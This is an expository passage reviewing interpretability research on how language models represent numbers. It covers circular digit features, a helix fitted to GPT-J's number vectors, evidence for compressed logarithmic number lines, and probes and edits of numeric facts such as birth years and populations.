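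*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) compared how well size and digit count explain the distances between number vectors in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The logarithm of a number's size explained 55 to 63% of the variance in these distances, and digit count explained 8 to 15%. However, digit count only measures how many digits a number has, and most of the test numbers above 10 were round, such as 30, 200 and 700, so the comparison hardly tests whether the models represent each digit on its own circle.

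### String similarity and numerical distance

If a model stores digits separately, 785 should resemble 685, since two of the three digits match. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) looked for this resemblance in models' answers, which also let them study closed models. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four open models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1.

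They compared the ratings with two measures of distance. Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other, so it is 1 for 100 and 200. The numerical measure is

1 − exp(−|log x − log y|),

which equals 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger, or 0.5 for 100 and 200. Together, the two explained about 73% of the variance in the ratings, averaged over the models. The numerical measure alone explained 61% and string distance alone 21%.

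The question "how similar are these numbers?" is ambiguous, so an answer influenced by the string isn't necessarily wrong. Marjieh and colleagues therefore also labeled the numbers as integers or text, using programming notation such as int(785) or str(785). String distance alone then explained 16% of the variance for integers and 31% for text. Its influence grew when the numbers were in an unfamiliar base. For Llama 3.1 70B, string distance explained 11% of the variance in base 10 but 37% in base 4, slightly more than the numerical measure did.

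Linear probes at layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B could estimate both numerical distance and string distance from the vector at the end of the prompt, but each probe's output also correlated with the other distance. The numerical probe's output had a correlation of 0.92 with numerical distance and 0.39 with string distance. The string probe's output correlated almost as well with numerical distance (0.53) as with string distance (0.65).

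These results don't identify the encoding behind the ratings. The numbers 785 and 685 also share a point on smooth circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. String distance also differs from distance on digit circles, because it counts a change from 3 to 4 the same as a change from 3 to 8, even though 4 is next to 3 on the circle and 8 is opposite it.

Marjieh and colleagues also gave the models a more practical test with only one right answer. For example, the models had to choose between test tubes at 685 and 791 parts per million when the compound was needed at 785. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly chose the tube whose number was more similar as a string, rather than closer in value, in 37% of three-digit problems and 47% of five-digit ones. The rates were 11% and 19% for Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.02% and 0.41% for GPT-4o.

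The string still strongly influences embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that these models' vectors for numbers follow string similarity more closely than numerical distance, even in recent large models. Google's embeddinggemma-300m, which is based on a language model, had one of the strongest correlations with string similarity and one of the weakest with numerical distance.

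## What is the number helix, and how well does it fit?

A line gives a number's approximate size, and circles give its exact remainders. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two in a formula they call a generalized helix and fitted it to GPT-J's vectors for the numbers from 0 to 99. They then tested whether GPT-J can add when the vectors the formula predicts replace its own.

### The formula

For a number a, the predicted vector at a given layer is

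h(a) = C·B(a),

where B(a) is a list of nine values:

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

For 47, the list is (47, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, −0.98, 0.19). The first value is the number itself, and the other eight are its coordinates on the circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a matrix whose nine columns are directions in GPT-J's 4,096-dimensional vector space. The formula multiplies each direction by the corresponding value in B(a) and adds the results.

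With only one period, B(a) has three values and the shape is an ordinary helix, like a spring. If the period is 10, a number goes round the circle once every ten steps while the linear term moves it steadily along the axis, so 47 sits one turn beyond 37. Every further period adds a cosine and a sine, so four periods give 2 × 4 + 1 = 9 values. The four circles share a single linear direction. Nobody can draw the resulting nine-dimensional shape, but the line together with any one of the longer circles is again an ordinary helix. (For whole numbers, eight dimensions are enough, because the sine for period 2 is always zero.)

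The helix includes a line as well as circles because, as Subhash Kantamneni explains in a post on the Alignment Forum, it isn't clear how a model could tell which of two numbers is greater from periodic features alone. The distances between GPT-J's vectors also suggest that the representation includes more than circles. The vectors for a and a+d get further apart as d grows, though more and more slowly. On the four circles alone, they would come back together as d approached 100, because 99 is next to 0 on every circle.

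### Fitting it to GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the formula separately at each layer:

1. They ran GPT-J on prompts of the form "a+b=" and saved the vector at the token for a.
2. They used PCA to describe each vector with 100 coordinates instead of 4,096.
3. They used linear regression to find the 100-by-9 matrix that best turns B(a) into those coordinates.
4. They reversed the PCA step to turn this matrix into C.

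The second step loses essentially no information. The vector at a doesn't depend on b, so each layer has only 100 different vectors, and 100 points always fit into 100 dimensions. The regression is much more constrained, because it has only 900 coefficients to fit 10,000 coordinates.

C can stretch and tilt the circles, so they need not be round or lie in separate directions. In GPT-J, the columns of C are mostly at right angles to one another. The main exception is that the linear direction overlaps with the sine direction for period 100. These two terms are also hard to separate in the regression, because a scaled copy of that sine wave accounts for about 61% of the variance of a straight line between 0 and 99.

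### The patching test

The main test is activation patching. In a prompt such as "12+38=", Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the vector at "12" with C·B(47) and measured how much the logit for 85 (47+38) rose. They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of prompts, using only sums that GPT-J gets right.

For comparison, they also patched in the real vector for 47, its first nine principal components, a fit with the circles but no line, and a fit with a ninth-degree polynomial in a. They repeated this for five other tasks. The table gives the rise in the right answer's logit at the layer where each method did best.

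| Task | Real vector | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

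On addition problems, the helix has 86% of the real vector's effect, and the principal components have 74%. PCA is a demanding baseline because nine principal components give the closest possible nine-dimensional approximation to a set of vectors, so the helix can't be closer to GPT-J's real vectors on average. Since the helix still does more to restore the answer, it must keep more of what GPT-J uses for addition, while losing variation that matters less.

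The polynomial scores only 37%. It can fit a trend or a single turn of the period-100 circle, but not ten turns of the period-10 circle. Its score is therefore a rough estimate of how well GPT-J does when it has a number's approximate size but not its units digit.

The linear term adds surprisingly little. Dropping it reduces the effect on addition by 0.38, less than 5% of the real vector's effect. The gap is probably not just noise, because the helix also outperforms the circles alone in four of the other five tasks, by similar amounts. But the gap doesn't measure how much GPT-J relies on a number's size, since the period-100 circle already carries much of the same information. The linear term matters most at the ends of the range, because the circles place 0 and 99 next to each other.

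The strict sine-wave probe that Štefánik and colleagues built also works without a linear term, but that doesn't rule out a linear component in the number representations of the models they tested. The frequencies of the probe's waves could take any value during training, and a slow enough wave is almost straight between 0 and 999.

The patching test measures only how much the right answer's logit rises, so we can't tell from it how often GPT-J would give the right answer with the helix in place of its own vector. GPT-J's wrong answers are mostly off by 10, and when the right answer is 85, a patch that raises its logit may also raise the logits of 75 and 95.

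### Controls

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether a formula with nine terms fits the 100 vectors simply because it is flexible. They shuffled the numbers before fitting, so that the vector for 47 might be paired with B(12). Patching in the shuffled helix had no meaningful effect on the answer, so the order of the numbers matters.

They also fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in its predictions for the other 20%. The helix and the circles still beat the principal components, so the formula can predict a usable vector for a number that wasn't used in the fit, although the 80% probably included numbers ending in every digit.

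In another test, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix with period 100 to all the numbers that don't end in 3, then projected 3, 13, 23 and so on up to 93 into the same space. Each landed roughly where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95. They were applying a criterion from Olah and Jermyn, who suggest that a set of points counts as one multidimensional feature if intermediate values fall between them, as when midnight on Tuesday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Because this test used only period 100, it supports a continuous circle at that period but gives little evidence about the circles with shorter periods.

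Patching shows that the helix is nearly sufficient for addition, but GPT-J might also store the number elsewhere in the vector. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore removed only the helix directions, at most nine of 4,096 dimensions, from the vector at a. This hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vector at that layer, so if there is a second copy of the number, GPT-J can't add with it alone.

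The fit also works for the second number in the sum, and in two other models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In both, the helix and the circles beat the other fits for most of the period counts, from one to four. For each count, the researchers kept the combination of periods that worked best across layers. In Pythia, the best single period was 100, the best pair was 10 and 100, and the best three were 5, 10 and 100. Period 2 came last, perhaps because the circle for 10 already separates odd numbers from even ones.

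The helix does much worse in the embeddings than elsewhere. Its effect rises sharply between the input and the output of GPT-J's first layer, which suggests that this layer helps prepare numbers for arithmetic.

### Tasks that need something else

The principal components outperform the helix in three of the six tasks: integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the number vectors probably contain structure that the helix doesn't capture. They don't identify this structure, but the tasks offer some hints about it.

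In integer division by 5, the polynomial does exactly as well as the helix. All the numbers from 45 to 49 give the same answer, so an approximate size is often enough and the short-period circles contribute less. The principal components come close to the real vector, so whatever the helix misses varies strongly between numbers.

The comparison for multiplication by 1.5 is somewhat unfair to the helix. The researchers used only even numbers to keep the answers whole, and the period-2 cosine is always 1 on those numbers. That leaves the helix with seven useful functions against nine principal components. This probably doesn't explain the entire gap of 1.49.

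Solving x − a = 0 only requires GPT-J to repeat a, yet the helix has just 68% of the real vector's effect and the principal components have 71%. GPT-J may copy a number partly through features that identify the token and have little to do with the number's value. We can't conclude much from the results for a modulo 2, because even the real vector raises the right answer's logit by less than 1.

### The break at 100

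All these fits stop at 99 because GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers in a different space. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded this after applying PCA to the model's representations of the numbers from 0 to 360 and finding that positions along the first component jumped at 100. The formula can't produce such a jump, because none of its nine functions changes abruptly between 99 and 100.

GPT-J's tokenizer doesn't split 100 into more tokens than 99, so the number of tokens can't be the cause there. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* describes a similar break in six newer models, including versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. The study compared the distances between vectors for numbers from 70 to 130 with two predictions. One used only the difference between the numbers' logarithms, and the other added a fixed amount for pairs on opposite sides of 100.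 Adding this amount improved the rank correlation with the real distances by 0.16 to 0.48 across the models. The same adjustment at 150, where the number of digits doesn't change, improved it by about 0.04 at most.

The break at 100 is roughly 4 to 13 times as large as the one at 10. It appears in Llama 3 even though 99 and 100 are each a single token. Llama 3's input doesn't show the digits inside a token, so the model has presumably learned to group 100 with 101 rather than with 99 from the way people use numbers in text.

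Despite the jump, three-digit numbers could lie on much the same circles as two-digit numbers, shifted in some other direction. The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-J come from an analysis of the numbers up to 359, most of which have three digits, so the periodic pattern clearly continues past 100. In the models that Štefánik and colleagues studied, a single set of waves was enough to read numbers on both sides of the jump. One could test for such a shift in GPT-J by fitting C to two-digit numbers, adding a constant shift and patching in the predictions for three-digit numbers.

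### What "numbers lie on a helix" means

Good evidence for the helix is limited to addition with numbers below 100, in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. In these models, a line and four circles capture most of the information that the model uses from a number's vector when adding that number to another. The rest of the vector can encode other information about the number, which other tasks may depend on.

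The claim also doesn't single out these nine functions, which leave out the periods of 20 and 50 that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared named shapes at the "=" token of the same three models. It found more support for ribbons (helices whose radius changes with the number) and tori than for a helix with one period. A good fit at the tokens for 47 and 38 also doesn't explain how the model gets from their helices to the one for 85.

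The helix is also compatible with digit-by-digit storage, since replacing its smooth period-100 circle with one that moves only when the tens digit changes would barely change the predicted vectors. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe decimal digits as a generalized helix with periods 10, 100 and so on.

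## Is there a number line inside the model, and is it compressed?

The line in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix runs only from 0 to 99, and GPT-J loses little accuracy at addition without it. Numbers in text cover a far wider range, and a rough idea of their size is often enough, for example to judge whether a city of 4,700,000 people is large. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) looked for a direction that encodes the size of numbers with up to ten digits.

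### Reading a value with a linear probe

Zhu and colleagues wrote 9,000 questions such as "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?", with 1,000 for each length from 2 to 10 digits. They ran the questions through Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral 7B and saved the vector at the last digit of the first number after every layer. They then trained a linear probe on 80% of the questions by minimising

Σ (log₂ x − w·h − b)² + λ|w|²,

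where x is the number, h is its vector, w and b are the probe's weights and offset, and the last term penalises large weights. The target is the logarithm of x because the numbers differ so much in size that fitting x itself is numerically unstable.

At every layer, the probe's predictions on new questions correlated very highly with log₂ x, but fewer than half were within 1% of the true number.

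These two results are compatible because the numbers cover a wide range. Across the dataset, log₂ x has a standard deviation of about 8.6, while a 1% error in x changes log₂ x by only 0.014. A probe with an R² of 0.999 would typically be off by about 20%, enough to read 47 as 39 or 57. Even a probe that detected only the number of digits and predicted an average value for each length would have an R² of about 0.99.

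In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the predictions bunched together by number of digits. By layer 10 they followed the true values closely, and by layer 30 they were noisier again. As a control, Zhu and colleagues trained probes to predict a random number with the same number of digits as the real one. These probes did worse, so the vectors must encode more than the number of digits.

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained similar probes on questions about which of two numbers is larger. For Mistral 7B, the R² was above 0.998 and the median error was 2.3%. Yet across the seven open models they tested, comparing the probe's two readings was no better than guessing when the numbers were within about 15% of each other. (The questions mixed ordinary and scientific notation, and the models' own answers were often wrong too.)

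"Linearly" in the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper means that the probe computes the value as a weighted sum of the vector's entries, not that the numbers are evenly spaced. Cacioli cites the paper as evidence for linear spacing that conflicts with findings of logarithmic spacing, but Zhu and colleagues used a logarithmic target in all their experiments.

### Three kinds of spacing

On a linear scale, the position of n is proportional to n. On a logarithmic scale, it is proportional to log n, so pairs of numbers with the same ratio are equally far apart. On a power-law scale, it is proportional to n^β, which is linear when β is 1 and approaches logarithmic spacing as β approaches 0. The table compares three gaps, with the gap from 10 to 20 set to 1 on each scale.

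| Spacing | 10 to 20 | 100 to 110 | 100 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Power law, β = 0.5 | 1 | 0.37 | 3.16 |
| Power law, β = 0.01 | 1 | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 0.14 | 1 |

Logarithmic spacing is of interest partly because of Weber's law of human perception, under which the smallest difference people notice between two stimuli is a fixed fraction of their size. A logarithmic line with equal noise everywhere has this property: if 10 and 12 are just far enough apart to distinguish, so are 100 and 120. Many psychologists think people place numbers on a compressed mental line of this kind, and several researchers have tested language models for one.

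### The spacing depends on the projection

A probe can't settle whether a model spaces numbers linearly or logarithmically, because the probe's training target favours one of the two. In a space with thousands of dimensions, n may fit well along one direction and log n along another. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) therefore compared a method that uses a training target with one that doesn't, in *Number Representations in LLMs*.

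They gave six models prompts that repeat numbers, such as "12=12, 985=985, 104=104, 93=", and saved the vector at the final equals sign. The numbers came from ranges around powers of ten, such as 1 to 20, 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020. They then reduced each vector to a single position, first with PCA, which doesn't use the number's value, and separately with partial least squares (PLS), which finds the direction that varies most closely with that value.

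To measure compression, AlQuabeh and colleagues averaged the positions in each group and estimated how many times larger each gap between neighbouring groups is than the previous one. The numbers in each group are about ten times as large as those in the group before, so this growth factor is 10 for linear spacing and 1 for logarithmic spacing. The table also shows how well the PCA positions preserve the order of the numbers, where 1 is perfect.

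| Model | Order, PCA | Growth factor, PCA | Growth factor, PLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

With PCA, all six growth factors are much closer to 1 than to 10. AlQuabeh and colleagues describe the models with the highest values as closer to linear, but even 1.33 corresponds to a power law with an exponent of only 0.12. With PLS, every growth factor is higher, because the target is itself evenly spaced. (The value for Mistral is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 8.28.)

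PCA's top direction captured only 31 to 60% of the variance, and in Llama 3.1 8B the numbers were poorly ordered along it.

A bigger problem is that the numbers in each group have about one more digit than those in the group before, so a direction that recorded only the number of digits would also have a growth factor of about 1. To check for this, AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with random letter strings that matched the numbers in token length. In Pythia and Mistral, these strings were also well ordered by length (0.89 in both), with growth factors of 0.53 and 0.60. The top direction captured only about half as much variance for letters as for numbers, so length probably isn't the whole explanation, but it could be a large part of it.

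### Distances between number vectors

Cacioli's study from March 2026 compares whole vectors, so it doesn't need to choose a direction. It mainly concerns the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences, such as "The number 70 is a quantity", and averaged each number's vectors over the sentences. Cacioli then calculated the distance between every pair of numbers, which gives a matrix of 325 distances for each layer, and did this with both straight-line distance and cosine distance. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors.

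Three formulas competed to predict the distance between m and n:

- **Linear:** a + b·|m − n|
- **Logarithmic:** a + b·|log m − log n|
- **Power law:** a + b·|m^β − n^β|

The logarithmic formula fit better than the linear one at all 16 layers in the second half of each model, with either kind of distance. At the layers where it fit best in Llama, it explained 83 to 88% of the variance, compared with 14 to 32% for the linear formula. The best-fitting power law had an exponent of about 0.01, which makes it nearly logarithmic. Cacioli later added Qwen2.5-7B, where the logarithmic formula also fit better than the linear one at every layer in the second half, though its fit was generally worse than in the other two models. The base version of Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern as the instruction-tuned one.

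The result concerns only distances. Cacioli notes that other smooth, compressed scales would fit about as well, and that the model doesn't have to store the logarithm as a single value. The numbers could lie along a curve that bends through many dimensions.

### Digit count, frequency and range

In Cacioli's analysis, the logarithm of size explained 55 to 63% of the variance and digit count explained 8 to 15%, each after controlling for the other. Numbers on either side of a digit boundary were noticeably further apart, but size had a larger effect. The number of tokens can't explain the result, since Llama 3 has a single token for nearly all of the 26 numbers while Mistral splits them into digits. Cacioli's result is better evidence that the models don't merely count digits than the experiment with groups around powers of ten, because it includes many pairs of equal length, such as 200 and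 700.

Small numbers are much more common in text than large ones. Cacioli counted about 6 million integers in web pages and found that the frequency of n falls roughly as n^−0.77. The logarithm of a number's frequency therefore falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of its size, so a direction that encoded how common a token is would look like a compressed number line.

As a control, Cacioli chose 26 nouns that the model found about as probable as the 26 numbers. The distances between the nouns' vectors correlated only weakly with frequency (0.04 to 0.17) and more strongly with meaning (0.41 to 0.66). This makes frequency an unlikely explanation for the distances between the numbers' vectors, though nouns differ from numbers in many ways. A more direct test would compare numbers of similar size but different frequency, such as 500 and 487. Cacioli's set doesn't allow this comparison because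 nearly all its larger numbers are round.

Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough interval, so an experiment with numbers from 100 to 110 could hardly distinguish logarithmic from linear spacing. AlQuabeh and colleagues suggest that narrow ranges explain some earlier reports of linear spacing. The difference is clear between 1 and 100, where the best straight line through a perfect logarithm has an R² of only 0.80.

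The choice of numbers within the range matters too, since both studies sampled small numbers more densely. *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead used every integer from 1 to 100, putting each into the sentence "The number is n." It tested the language models inside several image-and-text systems. In the stronger models, a logarithm fitted the positions along the top PCA direction with an R² of about 0.95, compared with about 0.73 for a straight line. The logarithmic fit was weaker in the other models. The compression therefore doesn't depend on uneven sampling. But it may depend on the model and layer, because positions along GPT-J's top direction after the first layer were roughly linear in the number over almost the same range.

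Models' answers also suggest compression. Marjieh and colleagues collected models' ratings of how similar numbers are. Numerical distance and string distance together explained 73% of the variance in these ratings when numerical distance was based on the ratio of the two numbers, but only 57% when it was the plain difference between them.

### Numbers in ordinary text

These experiments use bare numbers or simple template sentences, whereas *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) studied numbers in web pages, using Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. Bassi and Tomar labelled each number by its order of magnitude, so that 10 to 99 share one label and 100 to 999 the next. A linear probe could partly predict the label for new examples, with an R² between 0.54 and 0.69 at the best layer.

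But when Bassi and Tomar averaged the vectors for each label and applied PCA, the averages didn't lie along a line. Four or five directions were needed to capture 90% of the variance, and the labels were in no clear order. They also looked at sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that a separate network learns to break the models' vectors into simpler parts. At each layer they checked in the Gemma models, none of the 20 features that varied most with magnitude rose or fell steadily with it.

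Yuchi and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their probe's R² for Mistral 7B fell from above 0.998 on template questions to 0.51 on scientific papers. They suggest that numbers in papers play many different roles, which the model may represent in different directions. Web text has the same variety, so averaging over prices, years and page numbers could easily hide a number line that exists within each kind of number.

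### Does the model use the line?

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the direction their probe found affects Mistral 7B's answers. They pushed the vector at the last token of four-digit additions along the direction that predicts the answer's size. When they did this in layers 14 to 19, the model's answer increased in 73% of cases, well above the rate for a control push. In one example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 changed from 6455 to 12515. Any increase counted as a success, so the experiment shows that the direction influences the answer's size but not that the model reads an exact value from it.

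Another of their experiments suggests that the model doesn't use every value a probe can read. Mistral processes 5678 one digit at a time, and at the 7 a probe can read the number so far, 567. Zhu and colleagues replaced the vector at the 7 with the one from the same position in 9999, where the number so far is 999. The answer changed as if the input were 5698, with only the digit at that position replaced.

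Cacioli pushed vectors along a direction that predicts log size while the models compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". A linear probe can fit 26 numbers perfectly in 4,096 dimensions, and did so at every layer, so Cacioli also checked that the direction agreed with the top PCA direction. At layer 5 of Llama, the push shifted the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as a push in a random direction. At layer 23, where the distances were most clearly logarithmic, it had only 1.2 times the effect of a random push. Cacioli concludes that the layer with the clearest geometry is not where the comparison happens. The contrast between layers was much weaker in Mistral, where the push had 2.9 times the effect of a random one at an early layer and 2.3 times at a late layer.

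In the same comparison task, Llama's accuracy rose with the ratio between the quantities, as Weber's law predicts. Cacioli estimated that Llama needs a difference of about 20% to tell two quantities apart reliably, which is within the human range, although the confidence interval runs from 4 to 36%. The estimate for Qwen was similar but even less certain. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference. When the numbers were written in digits, Llama and Qwen chose the larger one 99.9% of the time, so they probably have something more precise than a number line that only reliably separates quantities about 20% apart.

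### A coarse line and precise circles

Štefánik and colleagues call sine waves the "decisively dominant" scheme for numbers in language models, while Cacioli finds that logarithmic size captures the dominant structure. These findings mostly don't conflict, because the two studies measured different things. Štefánik and colleagues tested whether a probe could recover the exact integer, which requires telling 47 from 48. Cacioli measured distances between numbers as far apart as 1 and 1,000.

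Suppose a model's vectors contain a logarithmic line on which each factor of ten spans 5 units, and a circle with period 10 and radius 1.

| Pair | Distance on the line | Distance on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1,000 | 15 | 0.62 |
| 47 and 57 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 47 and 48 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

No two numbers are more than 2 apart on the circle, so over the whole range, the distances between numbers depend mostly on the line. But if each reading has an error of up to 0.2, the line only places 47 somewhere between 43 and 51. The circle is precise enough to give the last digit, 7, and 47 is the only number in that interval ending in 7.

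On a logarithmic line, the same error covers a wider interval as numbers grow. For 470, the interval would run from 429 to 515, which contains nine multiples of 10, so the model would need a circle with a longer period, such as 100, to narrow down the number.

The 26 numbers Cacioli used are also badly suited to detecting circles. Sixteen are multiples of 10, which all share a point on the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, so those circles contribute nothing to 120 of the 325 distances between pairs. Cacioli planned to test for periodic structure if the three formulas fitted very poorly, but they fitted well enough that Cacioli did not run the test.

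The evidence for circles doesn't rule out a line. Kadlčík and colleagues removed the overall trend from the embeddings before plotting the waves, which would also remove any steady rise with number size. A line can also make up a fairly small part of a vector. In *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026) reconstructed numbers from embeddings with an R² of at least 0.95, although the principal components explained less than 40% of the embeddings' variance.

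In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) looked for size and remainders in the same vectors. In Qwen2.5-Math, they fitted one direction to the size of the numbers 1 to 9 and another to whether they were odd or even. The two directions were 88.8 degrees apart, so the model can change one property with almost no effect on the other.

But the choice of numbers partly explains this angle. The odd numbers from 1 to 9 average 5, and so do the even ones, so on an evenly spaced line the difference between the two groups would have no component along the size direction. The direction separating primes from composites was only 68.8 degrees from the size direction, which is expected because the primes in this range average 4.25 and the composites 6.75.

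A stronger test of whether a logarithmic number line and circles coexist would use numbers from 1 to 1,000 with every possible last digit, and fit the distances between their representations with a logarithmic term and circles together. Researchers could also replace n with log n in the helix formula and test whether patching works better, particularly above 100.

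## How do models encode years, ages and sizes?

A model can answer 1902 when asked what year the philosopher Karl Popper was born, even though his name, unlike the numeral "1902", contains no digits. The model learned the year in training, and its layers have to add it to the vector at the end of the name. That vector also needs room for Popper's year of death, nationality, profession and anything else a later question might require.

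### Reading dates from names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of people, artworks and places through the Llama 2 models and trained linear probes on the vector at each name's last token. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the probes reached an R² of 0.84 for the death years of historical figures from the last 3,000 years, 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books since 1950, and 0.91 for the coordinates of places. Nonlinear probes were barely more accurate. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers, which is consistent with these layers retrieving the facts.

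An accurate probe doesn't prove that the model has a timeline. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that if a model only stored which country each place is in, a probe could still produce a map by assigning each country the right coordinates. A probe could build a timeline from separate centuries in the same way. They therefore trained probes with one century left out at a time. For each person, they measured the share of other people whose predicted dates were closer to that person's true date than the person's own predicted date was. This share would be 0.5 by chance. In Llama-2-7B, it was 0.133 for the centuries left out and 0.129 for centuries included in training. When they left out countries instead, it more than doubled, from 0.071 to 0.170.

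Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the test with static word vectors, which only record which words tend to occur together. Averaging the vectors of the words in a person's name gave an R² of 0.42 to 0.57 for the year of death, compared with 0.78 for Llama-2-7B. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries did about as well as Llama on the people they covered (0.80 and 0.82). Llama's advantage over word vectors was mostly in placing people in the right century. Within a century, its predictions correlated only weakly with the true dates (0.12). Barenholtz concludes that a successful probe can't distinguish a representation of time from word associations.

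The low correlation within centuries is weaker evidence against a timeline than it seems. Llama's median error was 95 years, while death dates within one century have a standard deviation of only about 29 years. If the errors were normally distributed, even a smooth timeline with this much noise would give a correlation of about 0.2. Llama also did better than the static vectors when Barenholtz held out long blocks of time, though its R² fell to 0.19. The release dates, which Barenholtz didn't analyse, cover only 70 years, so century labels can't explain the probes' accuracy on those dates.

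These results don't show that the model uses the dates. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark took one neuron in Llama-2-7B that tracks release dates and held it at different values while the model completed prompts ending in "was written in 19". The predicted decade changed.

### Moving Karl Popper's birth year

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, made such edits systematically. They used six properties from the database Wikidata: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each property, they asked Llama 2 7B and 13B, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B about 1,000 well-known people or places. They saved the vector at the last token of each name, about 30% of the way through the layers, and recorded the model's answer, whether or not it was right.

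They then used partial least squares to find several directions that predict the answers, each capturing what the earlier ones missed. In Llama 2 13B, seven directions predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91, and four were enough to reach 95% of that R². Earlier probes on principal components had needed 50 to 100 dimensions.

Heinzerling and Inui call a representation monotonic if there is a direction u such that any three entities with values q_h > q_i > q_j satisfy

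x_h − x_j = α_hj·u and x_i − x_j = α_ij·u, with α_hj > α_ij > 0,

where x is an entity's vector. Taken literally, this would mean that two people born in different years differ in nothing else. The experiments test a weaker claim: adding more of u to one person's vector makes the stated year later. Heinzerling and Inui added each direction in 80 steps, covering the range of positions that occur naturally, at five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens around the end of the name.

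These are some of Llama 2 13B's answers for Popper, with the strength of the push scaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Push | Along the first direction | Along the fifth direction |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |

They measured monotonicity with Spearman's ρ, which compares the order of the pushes with the order of the answers and is 1 when the two orders match. ρ was 0.98 for the fifth direction and 0.91 for the first, even though the first is most closely related to the answers.

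ρ does not measure the size of the changes. When Heinzerling and Inui pushed the model's representation of the German town of Zittau towards a larger population, its answer went from 40,000 to 1.3 billion, then 7.5 billion, yet ρ was 0.98. They suggest that the model jumps to figures that are common in text, such as the populations of China and the world.

Averaged over 100 names that they had not used to find the directions, the effects in Llama 2 13B varied a lot between properties:

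| Property | Fit of the probe (R²) | Effect of the edit (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Population | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.88 |

Elevation was the hardest of the six properties to read but among the easiest to edit. Longitude is a special case because it wraps around at 180 degrees.

The edits also changed answers about other properties. For example, editing along a birth-year direction also changed the year of death the model gave (ρ = 0.68). On average, ρ was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for others in Llama 2 13B, and 0.65 and 0.53 in Llama 2 7B. (The published standard deviation for the 0.85 is too small to fit the values for population and longitude above, so the figures were probably averaged differently.) Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model has a general direction from small to large, and that it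 expresses this size as a year or a height depending on the question.

Some overlap reflects real correlations, since people born later tend to die later. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) uses these correlations as a baseline. In its sample of 402 people, birth year, death year and career start year all correlate strongly with each other.

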